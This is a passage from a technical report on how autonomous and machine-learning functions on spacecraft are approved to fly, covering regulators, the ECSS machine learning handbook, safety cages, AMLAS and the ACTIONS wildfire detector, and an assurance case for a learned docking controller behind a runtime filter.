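Even if the spacecraft is lost, a record of the event can help engineers prevent the same failure on another mission. In 2001, almost four years after Cassini launched, its team received a new requirement to stay in contact during the burn at Saturn. The spacecraft had no steerable antenna, and pointing its main antenna at Earth would have turned the engine well away from the best direction for braking. Nobody on Earth could have used the signal to save the burn, but if Cassini had failed, investigators would have had evidence of when and how.

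## What must be shown before an autonomous function may fly?

Several organizations can keep an autonomous function from flying, and each is concerned with a different part of the risk.

| Who can refuse | What a refusal stops | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Mission owner | Use of the function on its spacecraft | Whether the benefit justifies the risk to the mission |
| A space agency's safety board | Flights for the agency or near its crews | Whether every serious hazard has adequate controls |
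| Licensing authority | Launch, radio use or, in some countries, the whole mission | Public safety, debris and interference |
| Operator of the vehicle being approached | The approach | Danger to its own vehicle and crew |

How much say the other vehicle's operator has depends on the type of encounter. The partners in the International Space Station can turn away a visiting vehicle even if its own operator considers it safe, because the vehicle needs approval to enter the keep-out sphere. An operator whose satellite passes near a Starlink satellite cannot veto Starlink's software.

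No authority certifies onboard autonomy the way aviation authorities certify aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, issues a type certificate for an aircraft design that meets published requirements. NASA uses "certification" to mean an audit of the evidence that a design is ready for its intended use. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) notes that ESA and other space agencies had no finalized standards for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) proposes a certification process for robots on the Moon.

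### What the law covers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to authorize and supervise their companies' activities in space, but lets each country decide how. In the United States, the FAA licenses launches and reentries, the FCC licenses radio use, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses private imaging of the Earth. A company that wants to service satellites may need several of these licenses, but none depends mainly on whether its spacecraft can approach another one safely.

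An August 2025 executive order directed the Department of Commerce to propose a process for authorizing missions that existing rules don't clearly cover. Similarly, the FCC's July 2026 tracking rules are in dispute because Congress has not clearly settled which agency has authority over safety in orbit.

The EU's AI Act covers little onboard autonomy. It excludes systems used exclusively for defense and software that only follows rules written by people, which includes most flight software. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and spacecraft are not on its list of regulated products. A learned controller might still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical digital infrastructure, which might include some communications satellites. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the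 type of system.

The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, deals more directly with spacecraft. It would require operators to obtain authorization and meet rules on collision avoidance, debris and cybersecurity. It would also cover foreign operators that provide services in the EU. Under the Commission's text, most of the rules would apply from 2030. They mainly concern what a spacecraft and its operator must be able to do, so they would apply to a learned controller's effect on collision avoidance, for example, rather than to its training.

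### What the ECSS handbook recommends

There is no certificate for European projects to aim for, but they can use the ECSS handbook of November 2024. ECSS standards become binding when a customer writes them into a contract. A handbook only offers guidance, so suppliers can depart from it unless the contract requires them to follow it.

In August 2026, the list of handbooks in ECSS's *Space engineering* still showed the first issue. A binding document may follow, because ECSS (2025) lists a standard on machine learning software as "in production or planned". ECSS revised its general software standard in April 2025, but ECSS (2025) does not mention machine learning in its list of the main changes.

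#### Conditions and data

Engineers first define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the function to work. For a docking camera, these could include the angle of the Sun, the distance to the target and how fast the target tumbles. The operating envelope includes only the conditions in which they have shown the function to be acceptably safe.

Engineers check whether their data are accurate and cover the whole domain. For sets of fewer than 10,000 samples, ECSS suggests using 70 to 80 percent for training, 10 to 20 percent for tuning and 10 percent for a final test. With more than a million samples, 1 percent may be enough for the test. Engineers should use the test data only once, because a model that they keep adjusting to pass the same test may do worse on new data.

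The handbook mainly covers models that learn from a collected data set. Developers who use reinforcement learning would instead need to qualify the simulator that generates their data. Comparing InnoCube's simulated reaction wheels with the real ones before the network flew might have revealed the wheel problems missing from the simulation.

#### Testing and failure analysis

A model can do well on average but badly in a small, important group of cases. ECSS therefore suggests testing these groups separately, for example dark images or the most dangerous obstacles. Other tests add noise, present unfamiliar inputs, or flip bits in the model to imitate radiation damage. If engineers compress a network to fit the flight computer, they should retest it afterward, preferably on the flight hardware.

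As a rule of thumb, the ECSS handbook treats an F1 score above 0.9 as very good for a classification model, though it adds that the acceptable score depends heavily on the application. The F1 score combines the share of the model's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. That threshold would be far too lenient for docking, because a model with 0.9 on both measures misses one hazard in ten.

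Failure analysis treats the network as a black box. Engineers consider what would happen if it produced no result, a wrong result or a late one, or if its inputs were missing or wrong. In the handbook's example, a network estimates a lunar lander's height to decide when to fire the engines. Firing late could crash the lander, while firing early might only waste propellant, so the protection should focus on preventing late firing.

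#### The safety cage

A "safety cage" is a set of checks and backups around a neural network that stops its mistakes from causing serious harm. Runtime assurance is one way to build one. Others include a second sensor, a vote between several algorithms, and a person with a veto.

ECSS describes a cage that checks a network's estimate of a spacecraft's distance from a target. A Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that combines predictions with measurements, calculates the range of plausible distances. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, an alarm can make the spacecraft rely on other sensors or move away.

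This cage would catch a sudden jump in the estimate. It might miss a slowly growing error if the Kalman filter used the network's own estimates as measurements, because the range of plausible distances would drift along with the error. The cage therefore needs an independent source of distance data, as DART did.

ECSS advises engineers not to "mitigate ML with more ML". That counts against making a learned watchdog such as BetterNet the only protection.

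### The gaps that Thales Alenia Space identified

In *Assuring AI/ML-Enabled Safety-Critical Software in the Space Domain*, Petrucci (2025) of the European satellite manufacturer Thales Alenia Space examines where ECSS standards fall short. For critical software, the standards rely on independent reviewers to check the requirements, design and code. These checks don't fully transfer to a neural network, because its weights can produce dangerous behavior even when the code that runs it is correct.

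Petrucci therefore also wants reviewers to look for bias and missing cases in the data, test the model with deliberately misleading inputs, examine its resistance to radiation faults, and assess how well people can understand its decisions.

The proposed remedy, Aerosafe, builds these activities into the existing ECSS reviews. All projects would manage their data and check their requirements at each stage. The more critical ones would add independent verification of the model. For the most critical software, Petrucci recommends formal verification, redundancy and continuous monitoring.

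Formal verification is the hardest part of this remedy to carry out. *Software Product Assurance for Autonomous On-board Software (PASSIONS)* (2023), an ESA-funded study led by the technology company GMV, tried several techniques on example cases. The techniques for verifying a single model worked only for particular types of network, and the tools were not ready for industrial use. GMV still considers formal verification mandatory for highly critical systems, but would add tests and a safety cage because of these limits.

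Petrucci acknowledges that formal verification takes a lot of resources and that rare situations and changing conditions remain difficult. The presentation doesn't describe a mission that has used Aerosafe, so its main contribution so far is a plan for who should check what, and when.

### AMLAS and the ACTIONS fire detector

Aerosafe extends Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method developed at the University of York. In its six stages, engineers define the scope of the assurance work, derive safety requirements for the model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. Each stage produces evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

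The ACTIONS project applied AMLAS to a small satellite that would use onboard processing to detect wildfires and alert emergency services. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, from the University of York and the Scottish company Craft Prospect, developed the assurance case. The table follows the university's account in *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*.

| Requirement for the whole system | Requirement for the model | Result on internal test data |
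|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 m) or more outside the fire | Met |
| Find 95% of visible fires | Find 95% of fires that meet a published definition | 99.2% found |
| Raise no more false alarms than the existing service | At most 52 false alarms a month | 0% false alarms |
| Send an alert within 3 hours of a fire starting | None, because this depends on the number of satellites | Not applicable |

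The test undercounted false alarms because an algorithm had labeled the images, and some that it labeled as fires probably contained none. When the team tried other images, chosen independently of the model's developer, the model raised false alarms over densely built-up Tokyo. The team concluded that the system should not operate in such areas, which narrowed its operational design domain.

A percentage also can't show whether the model meets a monthly limit unless the reader knows how many images the model examines each month. If the satellite examined 10,000 fire-free images a month, a false alarm rate above 0.52% would break the limit of 52 false alarms.

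The team could not test the model in orbit, so it ran the model on flight-type hardware with a simulated satellite pass. It also accepted that the model could not distinguish a wildfire from some other sources of intense heat, so the satellite would send a compressed image with each alert for an expert to check. Docking leaves no time for such a check, so the assurance case for a docking controller has to rely on onboard protection.

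### An assurance case for a learned docking controller

According to *Safe AI* (2022), an assurance case should present evidence that the finished system is safe, not just that its developers followed good practice. The paper's outline for an autonomous spacecraft combines conventional verification of the planning software, verification of the neural networks and runtime monitoring.

Suppose that a company wants a learned controller, behind a runtime assurance filter, to dock the servicer from the earlier examples. The top claim could be:

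*From 100 m to contact with this satellite, under these lighting and communication conditions, the servicer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per approach of causing a damaging collision.*

The limit of 1 collision in 10,000 approaches is a choice, and the operator of the other satellite should agree to it. The company can't show by testing alone that the collision rate is below this limit. To be 95 percent confident, it would need about 30,000 independent, realistic approaches without a collision. Simulations could provide that many, but they would all share any error in the simulated physics. The safety case therefore divides this claim into subclaims that need different kinds of evidence.

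| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limits cover every serious hazard | Hazard analysis, with review by the other satellite's operator | Someone may have overlooked a hazard |
| The servicer knows its distance and speed well enough | Sensor tests in the expected lighting; an independent range sensor | Glare or reflections may mislead both sensors |
| The filter keeps the servicer within the limits, whatever the controller commands | Mathematical proof, code checks, and timing tests on the flight processor | The proof may assume more thrust than the servicer has |
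| The filter still works if the controller crashes | Tests that deliberately crash or overload the controller | The two may share a power supply or memory |
| The servicer can retreat or drift away safely after a fault | Simulated faults at many points along the approach | In the last few meters, drifting leads to contact |
| People have approved the limits and can withdraw permission | Signed approvals and rehearsals with realistic delays | A late change may bypass the review |

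Each subclaim also depends on assumptions that need their own evidence. For example, the servicer's speed limit of 0.33 m/s at 100 m allowed for a range error of 10 m and a thrust loss of 20 percent. The company would have to support both allowances with sensor and thruster tests. It would also need an onboard check that ends the approach if the thrusters deliver less force than assumed.

The safety case has to change during the approach. A range error of 10 m may be tolerable at 100 m, but it would make docking impossible. Limits on contact speed and sideways error must also replace the limit that keeps the servicer 20 m away. The company would therefore need separate evidence for the final stage, including tests of physical contact.

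The case should include the remaining doubts so that a reviewer knows what to ask about. For example, a reviewer might accept the risk of glare only if the servicer approaches with the Sun behind it. That condition would then become part of the top claim.

If engineers retrain the controller, the proof about the filter still holds, as long as it covers every command the controller can give. The company would still have to repeat any tests that depend on the controller's behavior, such as tests of how heavily it loads a shared processor. Runtime assurance still has a major practical advantage, because a safety case that relied on the controller being safe would need much more new evidence after each update.

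### Can a verified filter let an unverified controller fly?

Dunlap and colleagues argue that runtime assurance lets designers separate performance from safety, but the docking case supports this argument only under certain conditions.

Under the ECSS rules for classifying software, the burden of proof remains even with the filter. Categories run from A, the most critical, to D, and depend on how severe a failure could be and whether anything can compensate for it. A controller is in category A if its failure could be catastrophic and nothing could compensate. Adding a software filter that meets ECSS requirements can move the controller to category B, but the filter is then in category A.

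This trade is worthwhile if the filter is much simpler than the controller. The ECSS machine learning handbook excludes category A, so it would offer no guidance for using a learned controller alone here, but it could help with one in category B. The filter would have to meet the strictest requirements for conventional software. The mix-up between force and acceleration in the 2021 docking paper shows that a published proof is not enough by itself.

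The controller's quality still affects safety. A rough estimate of the collision probability per approach is

*P* ≈ *dq* + *s*

where *d* is the probability that the controller gives a dangerous command during an approach, *q* is the probability that the filter then fails to stop it, and *s* is the probability of a fault that defeats both of them and causes a collision. Suppose the filter fails on 1 in 10,000 of the approaches in which it has to intervene.

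| Dangerous commands | Faults that defeat both | Approximate collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| In 1 of 10 approaches | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| In every approach | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| In 1 of 10 approaches | In 1 of 1,000 approaches | 1 in 1,000 |

The servicer would only just meet the agreed limit if its controller gave a dangerous command on every approach. A shared fault, such as DART's velocity error, could matter far more. In the last row, a shared fault accounts for about 99 percent of the risk, so making the filter more reliable would barely help. Adding an independent sensor would help more.

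A filter also protects only against hazards that someone has turned into limits. A servicer could obey its limits on distance and speed while its thruster exhaust damaged the other satellite's solar panels. Engineers would also have to limit the direction and duration of thruster firings.

A safe approach does not guarantee a successful mission either. Suppose the controller docks on half of its attempts, the filter makes it retreat on the others, and the servicer has enough propellant for three attempts. If the attempts are independent, the servicer will fail to dock one time in eight without breaking a safety limit. Each new attempt also puts the other satellite at risk again. The mission owner therefore needs separate evidence about how often the controller succeeds, how much propellant it uses and how often the filter intervenes.

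A verified filter can therefore let a controller fly without a proof of its own, but not without testing.

### Technical readiness and trust

Even a strong assurance case doesn't ensure that people will use a system properly. The Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, by Hobbs and colleagues, therefore rate technical readiness and human trust separately, each from 1 to 9.

The readiness scale runs from an idea to software that several programs have used successfully in operations. Each level covers the evidence that the software works, its intended role and environment, the maturity of its code, and how operators work with it.

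Each level of the trust scale specifies who must accept the system. At level 1 the system's designer must find its performance acceptable, and at level 2 understandable. Levels 3 and 4 require the same of a tester. At levels 5 to 8, operators judge the system in increasingly realistic and varied conditions, and at level 9 the whole community of operators accepts it.

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* explains that the two ratings should rise together. A high trust level shows only that people accept and understand the system, so it can't replace evidence of safety.

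Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the readiness scale with a learned docking controller. At level 2, it docks a simulated spacecraft modeled as a single point. By level 3, its designers have recognized that it needs runtime assurance. It controls robots on the ground at level 5 and runs on the actual spacecraft hardware at level 6. At level 7, it flies in orbit, but its docking target is simulated by a computer on the ground.

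The learned controllers on InnoCube and the AFRL CubeSat have flown in orbit, as level 7 requires, but for a simpler task than docking. Neither is close to level 9, which requires successful operations in more than one program.

The scale would need some editing before anyone wrote it into a contract. Its description of the code at level 7 repeats level 3's, which refers to early prototypes, even though level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. This is probably a copying error.

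Hobbs and colleagues suggest adding a test with two spacecraft after practice with a simulated target and before an approach to a real one. The craft might fly 50 km apart while their software treats them as 1 km apart. A mistake would be much less likely to cause a collision, and engineers could still see how the controller handled real thrusters and communications. However, camera images would not show the target as it looks from 1 km away, and the test could not include physical contact. The company would need other evidence on both points before asking the target's operator to allow a real approach.
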